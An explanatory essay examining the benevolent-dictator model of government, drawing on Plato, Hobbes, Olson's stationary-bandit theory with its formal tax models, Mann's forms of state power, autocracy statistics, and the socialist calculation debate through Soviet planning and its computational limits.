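# The wise-ruler model of government, the limits of central control, and whether coercion still works

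## The wise-ruler model and the claims made about it

The wise-ruler model of government, now called benevolent dictatorship, holds that a society does best when one able and well-meaning person, or a small group, has unchecked power. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and it still has plenty of supporters. Kleinfeld (2014), in *Benevolent Dictatorship Is Never the Answer*, reported hearing it from government appointees and civil-society figures in a West African country with a sinking economy, and more often from American business people and international development workers. Supporters often cite the same few cases: Lee Kuan Yew, who curbed corruption in Singapore and made it rich; Paul Kagame, whose Rwanda became clean and efficient after the 1994 genocide; and China, which gets things built. One businessman at a conference Kleinfeld attended praised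 the Chinese ministers present for a hundred new airport runways, when Britain had not managed to add one at Heathrow.

Nearly everyone wants able and well-meaning leaders. Supporters of the wise-ruler model also believe that such leaders govern better when no court, parliament, election or rival can stop them, so a brilliant prime minister whom voters can dismiss does not fit the model.

Kleinfeld herself rejects the model, partly because the odds of getting a good ruler are poor. By her count, the twentieth century produced one largely benevolent dictator and one efficient but increasingly repressive one, both in tiny countries, against scores of kleptocrats, torturers and worse. This is a columnist's count with no stated rule for who belongs in it, so it suggests that the admired cases are rare but doesn't explain why. She also argues that politics is mostly a contest between values, in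 which a wise ruler has no special access to the right answer. Everybody wants the potholes filled, but somebody has to decide whose street comes first, and whether safe streets call for community policing or long prison sentences. She thinks people should ask which system prevents the worst rule instead of who could rule best.

### Autocracy, coercion and interdependence

An autocracy is a government whose citizens cannot remove those in power through free and fair elections. The term covers wise rulers, but also juntas, ruling parties, hereditary kings and brutal dictators. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), divides autocracies into closed ones, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive, and electoral ones, which hold such elections but without enough fairness or freedom of speech and association. It classes China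 as closed and Singapore and Rwanda as electoral, so all three of the admired cases are autocracies.

Coercion is getting people to act by threatening or using harm, rather than by paying or persuading them. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, where the victim acts to avoid harm, such as by handing over money to a robber at gunpoint. Most philosophers say "coerce" only when the threat succeeds, so a robber has not coerced a victim who refuses and is shot. Others use the word for the technique, whether or not it works. Asking whether coercion still works requires this wider usage, because under the narrower one coercion works by definition.

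Every state, not just a dictatorship, coerces people when it enforces its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual justification is that this coercion makes private cooperation possible among people with no ties of family or affection. Almost nobody in the dispute over the wise-ruler model wants a state with no coercion, so the dispute is about how much coercion can achieve and who can restrain the people using it.

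Interdependence here means that people, firms or states rely on one another's work and would lose much if exchange stopped. Some scholars use the word more loosely. In *Globalization*, Keohane and Nye apply it to any situation with reciprocal effects among countries or among actors in them, including flows of acid rain and pathogens as well as goods and money. Two countries that exchanged only acid rain would be interdependent in that sense, yet both would gain if the exchange stopped. The argument needs the narrower sense because only that sense is limited to cases where a ruler who wrecks the relationship also loses by it.

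### Threat, payment and persuasion

A ruler who wants people to do something can threaten them, pay them or persuade them. Kenneth Boulding, an economist and a founder of peace research, divided power in much the same way in *Three Faces of Power* (1989). The peace-studies site Irenees summarizes threat power as "You do something I want or I will do something you don't want". In exchange power, each side agrees to give something the other wants. Boulding called the third kind love, which Gleditsch, in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power*, explains as getting people to act through identification, respect or legitimacy. This is broader than persuasion, since a soldier may follow an officer he respects without hearing an argument.

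Boulding mainly argued that each kind of power is normally insufficient alone, and that the ability to bind people together often matters more than the ability to hurt them. Even an army, which relies on threats, is not much use if its soldiers will not fight as a team. Gleditsch admires the book and says it shaped his own research, but he also points out that Boulding chose his examples selectively and paid little attention to systematic evidence or to how to measure the different kinds of power. Boulding's ranking of legitimacy above threats is therefore best read as a fairly plausible hypothesis.

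In practice the methods mix. A review of Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books highlighted two of his rules, that markets exist only under the protection of political authority and that every form of authority makes some use of markets. Threats can also be hard to tell from payments. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off and an offer is a proposal to make them better off, so the difference depends on what the proposal is compared with. Kiener gives the standard example, from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used the comparison the slave himself would prefer, and so called it a threat.

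The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that even an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers a miserable wage after blocking every other job. An autocracy that has shut down independent employers and then pays its workers would fit that description. Someone who counts only arrests and shootings could conclude that such a government had replaced threats with payment, even though it was still coercing people through its control of jobs.

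### Four claims that people run together

Critics of the wise-ruler model make several different claims, often in one breath:

1. A wise ruler would govern a complex society badly.
2. Interdependence limits what central control can achieve.
3. Coercion yields less than it once did.
4. Power concentration is therefore no longer a serious danger.

Power concentration here means a state of affairs in which one person, group, company, state or AI system can override everyone else.

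The claim about governing badly concerns the ruler's knowledge and judgment, so it could hold for a ruler who never threatened anybody. The claim about interdependence concerns the society, so it applies to an elected planning ministry as much as to a king. The claim about coercion is that threats yield less than they used to, so it would be false if they had always yielded little.

The last claim differs from the others because it draws a conclusion, marked by "therefore". If the other three are true, a society under one unchecked ruler will be poorer and worse run than it might have been. This implies safety only if ambitious people notice the poor returns and don't bother seizing power, or if those who do seize it soon lose it. The first premise is doubtful because some people want power for its own sake or fear what will happen to them without it. Rulers like Mobutu Sese Seko, who held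 power in Zaire for more than three decades, count against the second.

Mobutu took power in the Congo in a coup in 1965 and ruled until 1997, leaving the country much poorer than he found it. According to The National Interest's *The Political Roots of Poverty*, he used foreign aid and nationalised assets to buy loyalty. He stayed in power for 32 years, even if it is true that he governed badly, that no central office could have run so large a country well, and that fear did not make the Congolese productive. He needed only enough money to keep his backers from defecting, which is much less than a thriving economy produces. The same article puts aid to the average autocracy at about $8 per head, and estimates that this may raise a poorly performing leader's chances of survival by 30 percent or more.

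The global spread of autocracy is also evidence against the idea that the danger has passed. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Over the same two decades, the number of countries becoming more autocratic rose from 12 to 44. The rise in population share depends heavily on India, which has about 17 percent of the world's people. Our World in Data, using the same classification, lists India's 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights. The number of autocracies rose less sharply, from a low of 82 in 2004 to 92. A defender of the optimistic view could add that the world had only 36 democracies fifty years ago. But anyone who thinks that skill, trade and trust have made unchecked power unworkable has to explain why autocracy has been spreading.

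### Governing well and keeping power

Understanding Mobutu's career requires distinguishing between governing well and keeping power. Governing well means providing what the population needs, such as security, roads, schools and rising incomes. Keeping power means stopping anyone from taking it away. In a working democracy, leaders must govern well to some extent to keep power, because voters can punish failure. A ruler who cannot be voted out needs to govern well only as far as his power depends on the people who suffer when he governs badly.

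Gleditsch attributes the fall of communist rule in Eastern Europe largely to opportunistic members of the elite, who defected once they came to believe it was unviable. Many of them later regained political influence. Economic failure presumably fed that belief, but the economies had been disappointing for a long time before 1989, and the regimes lasted until enough insiders changed their minds about the regimes' future. Bad government weakens a ruler when it affects the people who keep him in power, and an able autocrat can prevent that for decades.

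### Strong government and unchecked government

The praise for Chinese runways combines two traits that a government can have separately, the strength to carry out its decisions and the freedom to act without anyone being able to stop it. In the standard account of the difference, *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) defines despotic power as the range of actions a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. He defines infrastructural power as the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and put its decisions into effect throughout its territory. His example of despotic power is a ruler he calls a Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have it done. Historical rulers of this kind, though, had trouble getting at a subject once he was out of sight.

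Since a state can be high or low on each kind of power, there are four pure types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A modern democracy can tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce its will within a day almost anywhere it governs. Yet its politicians cannot openly kill their opponents or seize their property. Mann calls such states despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. South Sudan and Yemen are the reverse. Nord and colleagues list both as closed autocracies, though neither state is infrastructurally strong.

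Supporters of the wise-ruler model want the authoritarian state in the table, with a good person in charge. They have to show that the lack of checks on the ruler makes the state stronger, and Mann doubted that it did. He thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some reach into society in exchange for their despotic power, and noted that neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is a single comparison made in passing, but it is some evidence against the assumption that a ruler gains capacity by removing restraints.

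Mann argued that infrastructural power has grown over the long run of history, with literacy, coinage, roads and telegraphs, while despotic power has only gone up and down. That record is no evidence that despotism is dying out, and a despot who took over a modern state would have greater reach than any Roman emperor. Mann also thought that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, and so is more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups, even in a democracy. A modern ruler may well get less from threatening a skilled worker than past rulers got from threatening a peasant, yet be able to threaten far more people, far more quickly.

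### Who holds which view

Admirers of Lee and Kagame fully accept the wise-ruler model, and the economist Mancur Olson partly supported it by arguing that even a selfish ruler, if secure enough, gains from his subjects' prosperity. Friedrich Hayek is the best-known source for the view that no central authority can know enough to run a complex economy. Gene Sharp, the theorist of nonviolent action, and Boulding both stressed how much a ruler depends on people's cooperation, although Boulding complained that Sharp still overemphasized threats. Nord and colleagues clearly think concentrated power is a growing danger. Fewer people openly argue that it is not, and that view seems to appear mostly by implication, when someone argues that dictatorship does not work and leaves the listener to infer that nobody need worry about it. A newer dispute, which appears in *AI #161 Part 2*, is over whether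 people should still make the major decisions about law and economic policy once superintelligent AI exists.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The claim that wise rulers govern badly would be seriously weakened if autocracies grew as fast as democracies and were as good at avoiding disasters. If interdependence makes central control more damaging, economies that rely more on skill and exchange should lose more from it. Showing that coercion yields less than it once did would require long-run success rates for repression, conquest and economic pressure, and some estimate of what the winners gained. The danger of concentrated power depends on how long bad rulers last, how many people live under them, and what it takes to remove them.

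## The case for a wise ruler

### Ruling as a skill

Plato's argument for a wise ruler starts by comparing governing to other skilled work. In *The Republic*, a dialogue from about 375 BC, Socrates argues that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man, rich or poor, goes to a physician. He illustrates this with a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. Readers usually take the captain to stand for the people of a democracy. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says steering can be learned. They drug the captain and take the stores. A real pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but this crew would dismiss him as a star-gazer.

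Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he thought only they know what is truly good and just. Few people have the necessary gifts, so the city has to find and train those who do. In *The Republic*, Socrates wants the city to watch candidates from youth and give them tasks in which they might easily forget the city's interest or let someone talk them out of it. The city also tests them with toil and pain, then terrors, then pleasures. Only those who pass at every age may rule, and under the full scheme of education nobody rules before fifty.

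Plato did not rely on good character alone. His rulers and soldiers own nothing beyond necessities. They live and eat together as if in a camp, receive a fixed wage that covers only the year's expenses, and may not touch gold or silver. If they had land and money of their own, Socrates says, they would become "enemies and tyrants instead of allies of the other citizens". The rulers should also not want to rule. Socrates says in eight places that philosophers will have to be compelled to do so, according to *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which suggests that a law compels them. Rulers who must obey such a law are not quite unchecked, so Plato's city fits the wise-ruler model less closely than people tend to assume.

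Some people can live like this, though critics since Aristotle have doubted it. The Teutonic Knights took vows of poverty and chastity and governed Prussia from the thirteenth century until 1525. But a ruling group whose members own nothing can still be greedy on behalf of the group. In 1454 the Prussian towns and nobles rebelled against the Knights and asked the king of Poland to take over.

A common reply to the ship story is that a pilot knows how to reach a port but has no special authority over which port to sail for. Much of politics is about choosing the destination, as Kleinfeld's potholes suggest. Plato would answer that philosophers also know the right destination, because they understand goodness itself. His argument then works only if such knowledge exists and other people can recognise who has it. The sailors in his story cannot tell a pilot from a star-gazer, so they are unlikely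 to pick the right man.

Picking the wrong one would be costly, since Socrates also holds that the most gifted people turn out exceptionally bad if their education fails. And he wants the public to believe a useful lie, that God mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and brass and iron into everyone else. People who believe that will find it hard to notice when the selectors have made a mistake. (Karl Popper's better-known objection concerns how to get rid of rulers, not how to pick them.)

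### Hobbes on undivided power

Thomas Hobbes cared much less about a ruler's wisdom than about making sure that nobody else shared or limited the ruler's power. In *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in exile around the end of the English Civil War, he argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. Farming and trade are then hardly worth the trouble, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. To escape, people agree with one another to obey a sovereign, who may be one person or an assembly.

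Hobbes had two reasons for thinking that a ruler's power should be neither limited by law nor shared. First, if a king must obey the law, somebody has to judge whether he has broken it, and whoever has the last word on that is the real sovereign. If the law binds this judge too, he needs a judge in turn, and the chain ends only with someone whom no law binds. Second, if king and parliament share power, nobody can settle a quarrel between them, and they will fight, as Hobbes thought had happened in England.

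Hobbes preferred a king to an assembly, partly because a king cannot disagree with himself. He also thought a king's private interest matches the public's, since no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. Olson (1993) later built a theory on a similar idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*.

John Locke objected that Hobbes's subjects were avoiding polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of a lion. England's later history also counts against the claim that divided power must lead to war. As Olson tells it, by 1689 no party in England's conflicts was strong enough to defeat all the others. Their leaders settled for a Parliament that included them all, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. After that, property and contracts were probably safer in Britain than anywhere else. No single person had final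 authority over everything, and the settlement held because each side expected a fight to leave it worse off. Hobbes may still be right about countries where one side can hope to win outright.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Few philosophers now defend absolute monarchy, but Jason Brennan has revived the idea that political power should depend on knowledge. *Against Democracy* (2016) begins with voters' ignorance. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter has almost no reason to study trade policy or question pleasant beliefs. Yet voters together impose taxes, prison sentences and wars on people who had no say. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. He thinks citizens have a right to competent government, much as the defendant has a right to a competent verdict.

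He calls his alternative epistocracy, meaning rule by the knowledgeable, and suggests several forms of it. Voters might have to pass an exam, or those who passed might get extra votes. A council of experts might veto bad laws. The government might also act on statisticians' estimates of how a better-informed public would vote.

The philosopher David Estlund had already objected to arguments of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that being right about a policy does not make someone the boss of everyone else. Brennan answers that he is only denying the incompetent a right to rule, not claiming one for experts. A more practical worry is that whoever writes the exam controls who can vote. Well into the 1960s, Southern states in America used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan accepts that politicians would abuse an epistocracy to some extent and asks whether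 it would still do better than democracy. Nobody knows, because no modern country has tried it in the form he proposes.

Brennan's argument only partly supports the case for a wise ruler, because his proposals spread power among many people and keep constitutional limits. Even if ignorant voters should have less influence, it does not follow that one well-informed person should govern with nobody able to overrule him.

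### The stationary bandit

Olson made a case for autocracy that does not require the ruler to be wise or virtuous. As a student, he read about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best government because the king owns the country and will fix what is wrong with it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson was a convinced democrat, but he could not deny that an owner has an incentive to keep his property productive.

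His theory begins with roving bandits. A gang that is only passing through takes everything it can, since the next gang will take whatever it leaves. Villagers who expect this produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. If one gang is strong enough to hold the territory, its leader can collect every year, and he gains more by taking only part of the harvest and leaving people a reason to plant. He drives off other thieves because they steal what he could tax, and he forbids murder because it deprives him of taxpayers. People can now keep whatever is left after tax, so they save and invest, and next year there is more to tax. The bandit has become a government, and he will even pay for a road if it raises incomes enough that the extra tax covers the cost.

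Olson got the idea from a book about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, including a large force led by a man known as White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. A single biography of one warlord illustrates the theory but does little to test it.

The important flaw in the villager's comparison is that the owner of a single house has to compete with other landlords, while the autocrat in effect owns everything in the country, including everybody's labour, and can charge a monopoly price for its use. Olson likened him to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle for his own benefit. The autocrat's demand for money also has no natural limit, because armies, prestige and conquest can absorb far more of it than palaces.

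### The formal version

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, put the theory into mathematics, and a simple example shows how it works. Let output be 1 when there is no tax, and suppose that it falls in a straight line as the tax rate t rises, so that Y = 1 − t. The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times output:

t(1 − t) = t − t²

Each small increase in t changes revenue at the rate 1 − 2t, which falls to zero at t = 0.5. A ruler with no other income therefore takes half of output. Output drops to 0.5 and he collects 0.25. At a rate of 0.6, he would collect only 0.24 because output would shrink to 0.4.

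Next, suppose that the rulers are a group who also earn a share s of the country's market income. McGuire (2015), in *Invesment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, gives such a group's share of total output as s + (1 − s)t, which is what its members earn plus the tax they take from everyone else. (They pay the tax too, but it comes straight back to them.) The group's income is its share times output:

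(s + (1 − s)t)(1 − t)

This is highest when (1 − s)(1 − 2t) = s, which gives

t = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s))

| Rulers' share of market income (s) | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even split in every row comes from the straight-line assumption, but the fall in the tax rate doesn't depend on it. McGuire and Olson proved that a majority earning its living in the market always takes less from others than an autocrat would. They also proved that a majority with a large enough share of income takes nothing, because taxes would reduce its own earnings by more than it gained from the transfer. The threshold is 0.5 in the example only because the example leaves out the taxes that pay for public goods, such as courts, roads and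 defence, which benefit everybody. McGuire points out that those taxes already do some damage, so a ruling group stops taking transfers at a smaller share of income. If public goods required a tax of 10 percent, the threshold in this example would fall to about 0.44.

The ruler's share also determines how much he spends on public goods. According to *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001), he keeps spending until the last unit adds 1/t units of output, where t is the tax rate. At a tax rate of 0.5, that is two units. Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 and would raise output by 15. The country would gain 5, but the ruler would collect only 7.5 in extra tax and lose 2.5, so he does not build it. If taxes did no damage, a benevolent government would keep spending until the last unit added just one unit of output.

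A selfish ruler may, however, spend more on public investment than a society in full agreement would, though his subjects are still worse off. McGuire found that heavy taxes can make people poor enough to work longer hours, which makes public investment more valuable.

Local democracy would not repair the damage. Azfar and McGuire imagined an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government, with full power to tax and spend for its residents. The autocrat's taxes are already so high that another tax would hurt the residents more than the extra public goods would help them. The residents want a lower total tax, but their government has no power to lower it, so it does nothing.

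### How far self-interest imitates benevolence

Under the model's assumptions, a selfish ruler who expects to stay in power will keep the peace, leave his subjects enough to make work worthwhile, and build some of what a kind ruler would build. This is an enormous gain over anarchy. History offers the theory some support. Andersson (2022), in *Fiscal capacity in non-democratic states*, notes that non-democratic states introduced most income taxes, and did so in peacetime, which is roughly what one would expect from a ruler planning for a steady income. But Andersson also argues that political institutions help to solve a commitment problem that hinders investment in taxation, which suggests that even an autocrat can benefit from such institutions.

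A self-interested ruler stops acting like a wise one when he expects a short tenure. Suppose that a workshop is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last thirty years will collect 150 by leaving it alone. One who expects to last ten years will collect only 50, so he gains more by seizing it. Olson added that such a ruler also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money, and that a ruler with no future behaves like a roving bandit.

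A ruler can promise not to confiscate anything, but no court can hold him to it. Even subjects who believe he means well may hesitate to build a factory that will take thirty years to pay for itself, because they do not know how his interests will change or who will succeed him.

Olson's bandit also taxes only to raise revenue. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lecture 2*, lists two other reasons a ruling elite might tax the middle class. One is to change the price of labour and other inputs. If taxes lead middle-class employers to hire fewer workers, wages fall and the elite's own businesses profit. The other is to consolidate power by keeping possible challengers poor. Rulers with these aims may raise taxes past the point where revenue peaks, because they benefit from the damage to the middle class.

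McGuire's theory offers less support for the wise-ruler model than its advocates might hope. He assumes that the ruler is secure, spends nothing to stay in power and knows accurately how people will respond to his policies, which is true of few real rulers. In his model, a perfectly benevolent dictator also makes exactly the same choices as a society in full agreement, because both want the same thing, so the dictator's freedom from checks doesn't affect the result. Anyone who prefers a dictator has to point to something that a well-meaning government could do only if nobody could stop it.

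### The practical case

Speed is the most obvious possible advantage of a wise ruler. A ruler who needs nobody's consent can have a runway built while a democracy is still holding hearings. If the plan is good, the time saved is a benefit. But hearings also let people whose houses stand in the way explain how the plan would harm them, and a ruler who skips hearings can carry out bad plans just as fast.

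Supporters also say that a secure ruler can think further ahead, while an elected leader who faces the voters in two years has little reason to impose hardship now for benefits in twenty. Olson accepted that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, and that democracies lose considerable efficiency as a result. But he thought investors care more about whether their rights will outlast the present leader. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even though it should earn more in the dictatorships because it is scarcer there.

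The argument about lobbies is stronger, and Olson supplied the arithmetic. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so its members bear less than 1 percent of any damage they do to the economy. They profit from seeking more favours until the damage is at least a hundred times their gain. An autocrat who takes half of all income stops when the damage is twice his gain. Olson therefore warned against concluding that democracies necessarily redistribute less than dictatorships. A democracy dominated by lobbies could well do worse than a secure autocrat. But an autocrat also has backers to satisfy, as Mobutu did, and no opposition party or free press can expose what he gives them.

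The remaining argument for a wise ruler is speed in emergencies. In an invasion or an epidemic, delay can kill people, and one person can decide faster than a parliament. Committed republicans have often accepted this. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, normally for no more than six months. In May 1940 the British Parliament gave the government sweeping powers over people and property, and the country held no general election until the war in Europe was over. But a revolt in the House of Commons had brought down Neville Chamberlain earlier that month, and in 1945 the voters dismissed Winston Churchill while Britain was still at war with Japan. Both states gave their leaders great power in a crisis without making it permanent, but under the wise-ruler model nobody can take that power back.

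## The argument that no ruler can know enough

Even the ruler Plato wanted, honest, able and interested only in his subjects' good, would have to decide how much steel the country needs and where the next railway should go. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could make such decisions well for a whole economy, in what historians call the socialist calculation debate. The critics were originally arguing against socialist planning boards, which might answer to an elected parliament, so some of the arguments do not apply to a dictator who leaves the economy alone.

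### Mises on calculation without prices

Mises (1920) started the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* by imagining a state that owns every factory, mine and machine and hands out consumer goods by coupon. People who dislike their share can swap. If one cigar regularly trades for five cigarettes, the state can see how much people value each. But because the state owns every blast furnace, nobody buys or sells them, and they never acquire a price.

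A state deciding whether to build a railway has to weigh cheaper transport for some goods against the iron, coal, machines and labour that could have made something else. A private company adds up the costs in money and compares them with the savings. The planners have only quantities in tonnes and hours, with no common unit for adding iron to labour. They may know exactly which consumer goods people want and still not know which way of producing them takes the least away from other production.

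Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises answered with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour in all. One takes eight hours of direct work plus two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. The other takes nine hours of direct work plus one unit. The first uses twice as much of the raw material, but a planner who counts only hours will ignore that difference even when the material is scarce.

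Prices avoid this difficulty because the people bidding for iron have different uses for it in mind, so the price reflects what others would have to give up. Mises thought these values arise only through the bidding, so an official could not collect them in advance.

Mises went too far in concluding that socialism makes rational production impossible. The Soviet Union had a planned economy for about six decades, during which it built up heavy industry and launched the first satellite. Soviet planners could look up foreign prices and copy foreign techniques, so this was not a pure test, but a country can evidently run on rough estimates with some waste. Mises allowed that an economy that never changed could do without calculation, so the amount of waste presumably depends on how fast things change.

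### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a single mind with all the relevant facts could work out the best use of resources by logic alone, but objected that no mind ever has them all. An economy runs largely on dispersed knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances that is spread over many people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Experts may well know more chemistry than either of them, but they can't put the machine or the ship to better use without knowing that it is available.

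Econlib's *Russ and Pete’s Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* contrasts this argument with that of Mises, who had also stressed the lack of incentives under socialism. Hayek argued that planners would lack the information they needed even if incentives were no problem, so his point applies even to a perfectly well-meaning ruler.

Hayek's example was tin. Suppose somebody finds a valuable new use for it, or a mine closes. Either way, there is less tin for everyone else, and the price rises. A firm that makes tin cans now has a reason to use less, even if it doesn't know why the price rose. Some of its customers switch to other materials, whose prices also rise, and the people who use those materials economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know what happened. A planning board would have to find out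 about the mine, work out who could most easily do without tin, and send each of them an order.

Reports from the tin users could give the board only some of the knowledge it needs. They could tell it about the half-empty ship, for example, if they arrived before the ship sailed. But a central office usually works with statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that the person who has it can use it but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced foreman may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to say what he hears. And some knowledge does not exist until somebody has to choose. A canner may not know how much tin she could do without until the price goes up and she has to look for ways to save it.

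*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's diagnosis, that knowledge is dispersed and changes too fast to centralise, from his claim about institutions. One can accept the diagnosis without wanting markets for everything. The price of tin leaves out the harm from the smelter's smoke unless the smelter has to pay for it. Prices also reflect what people want only to the extent that they can pay, so a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread.

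### Lange's market socialism

The Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices and argued that they could set them by trial and error. In his scheme, as Jacek Kochanowicz describes it in an introduction to Mises's essay, people buy consumer goods in an ordinary market. The managers of state firms choose the cheapest way to produce and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of all inputs, raising them when there is a shortage and lowering them when there is a surplus. Lange thought this would allow more equal incomes and better long-term investment than capitalism. He was grateful for Mises's challenge and suggested that the board put up a statue of him in its great hall.

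Lange's reply refutes, at least in theory, the claim that only private owners can produce usable prices. If a shortage of tin leads the board to raise the price, the canner economises just as she would in a market. Hayek replied that the board would need many inspectors to check whether managers had found the cheapest method, because a firm's accounts would not show this. Prices would also adjust more slowly, because traders in a market can change a price when they see a reason to, while a board first has to notice the shortage. The board will also be tempted to set one price for goods that differ by grade and place.

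Lange also gave up much of the planners' control. They still decide on public goods and the overall rate of investment, but they no longer tell anybody what else to produce. Someone who cites Lange to defend central control is therefore defending a system in which local managers make most of the decisions.

### How the Soviet Union planned

The Soviet Union did not adopt Lange's scheme. Its State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up a balance sheet of expected supplies and needs for each major good and tried to make the two sides match. But every correction to one balance sheet upset another.

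Suppose that the country wants 100 tonnes of steel for final use. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for rails and machinery. The 100 tonnes of steel need 50 tonnes of coal, which need another 5 tonnes of steel, which need another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. In matrix form, total output x has to satisfy

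x = Ax + d

where d is what people want for final use and A is a table of how much of each good goes into making each other good.

A clerk could balance a plan for two goods in a few minutes. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) quotes the economist Alec Nove's figures for the Soviet Union of 1983, which had close to 50,000 industrial establishments and 12 million different products, counting each type of ball bearing and size of brown shoe. Gosplan, the state planning agency, could not balance 12 million products, so it worked with broad groups. A plan made this way can balance for shoes as a group even if the shops have none in the sizes people wear.

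Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gave more figures in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. By his account, the government set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. Reviewing each price once a year would have meant settling 88,000 prices every working day. He also cited official statistics that listed 234 of 277 basic consumer goods as missing from state shops. Maltsev fiercely opposed socialism, and he was writing as the system collapsed, when shortages were probably worse than in a normal Soviet year.

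Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, presents allocation as the main problem with Soviet planning, although people often blame laziness or perverse targets. Even a motivated manager could not make tractors if the plan sent him the wrong steel. The review says that managers had strong incentives, since success could bring promotion or a move to Moscow, and failure could end a career or, under Stalin, a life. Some targets were perverse, and factories judged by quantity had a reason to turn out ten million defective items instead of slightly fewer good ones.

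### Computing the plan

The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the coming year, a line Maltsev repeated in his foreword to Mises's essay. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, two defenders of planning, argued that modern machines had removed this obstacle. They proposed planning in physical units and labour time and repeating the balancing until it converges (summarised in Fernández Salguero, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, 2026).

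The arithmetic supports the claim that computers could handle the calculations for central planning. A table showing how much of each of 12 million products goes directly into making each one would have 144 trillion entries, but nearly all would be zero, because few products are direct inputs to any one thing, such as a shoe. If each product has 100 direct inputs, only 1.2 billion entries are nonzero. One round of balancing takes about that many multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

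Balancing a plan is much easier than finding the best one, however. The balancing method starts from a given list of final goods and one given recipe for each product. A planner who wants to choose among recipes, products and locations has to solve an optimisation problem. The standard tool is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. Shalizi gives the number of steps that the best methods of 2012 were guaranteed not to exceed, for n variables, m constraints and an allowed error of ε, as proportional to

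(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the time needed to compute a plan rises roughly as n to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could handle 12 million variables in one second. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place as a separate variable. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. As far as anyone knew, computing the best prices and leaving firms to do the rest was no easier than computing the best plan.

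The thousand-year estimate should not carry much weight today, because it depends on 2012 hardware and on a guarantee that covers every possible problem, including far harder ones than an economy may present. It also holds the planner to a higher standard than the market. Markets do not find the best allocation either, and Hayek never said they did. A planner who got within 10 percent of what a market achieves might satisfy plenty of people. Shalizi points out that tolerating more error saves little time, since the allowed error, ε, affects computing time only through its logarithm, but that applies to methods that guarantee how close they come to the best allocation. A rough plan with no guarantee could take much less computation.

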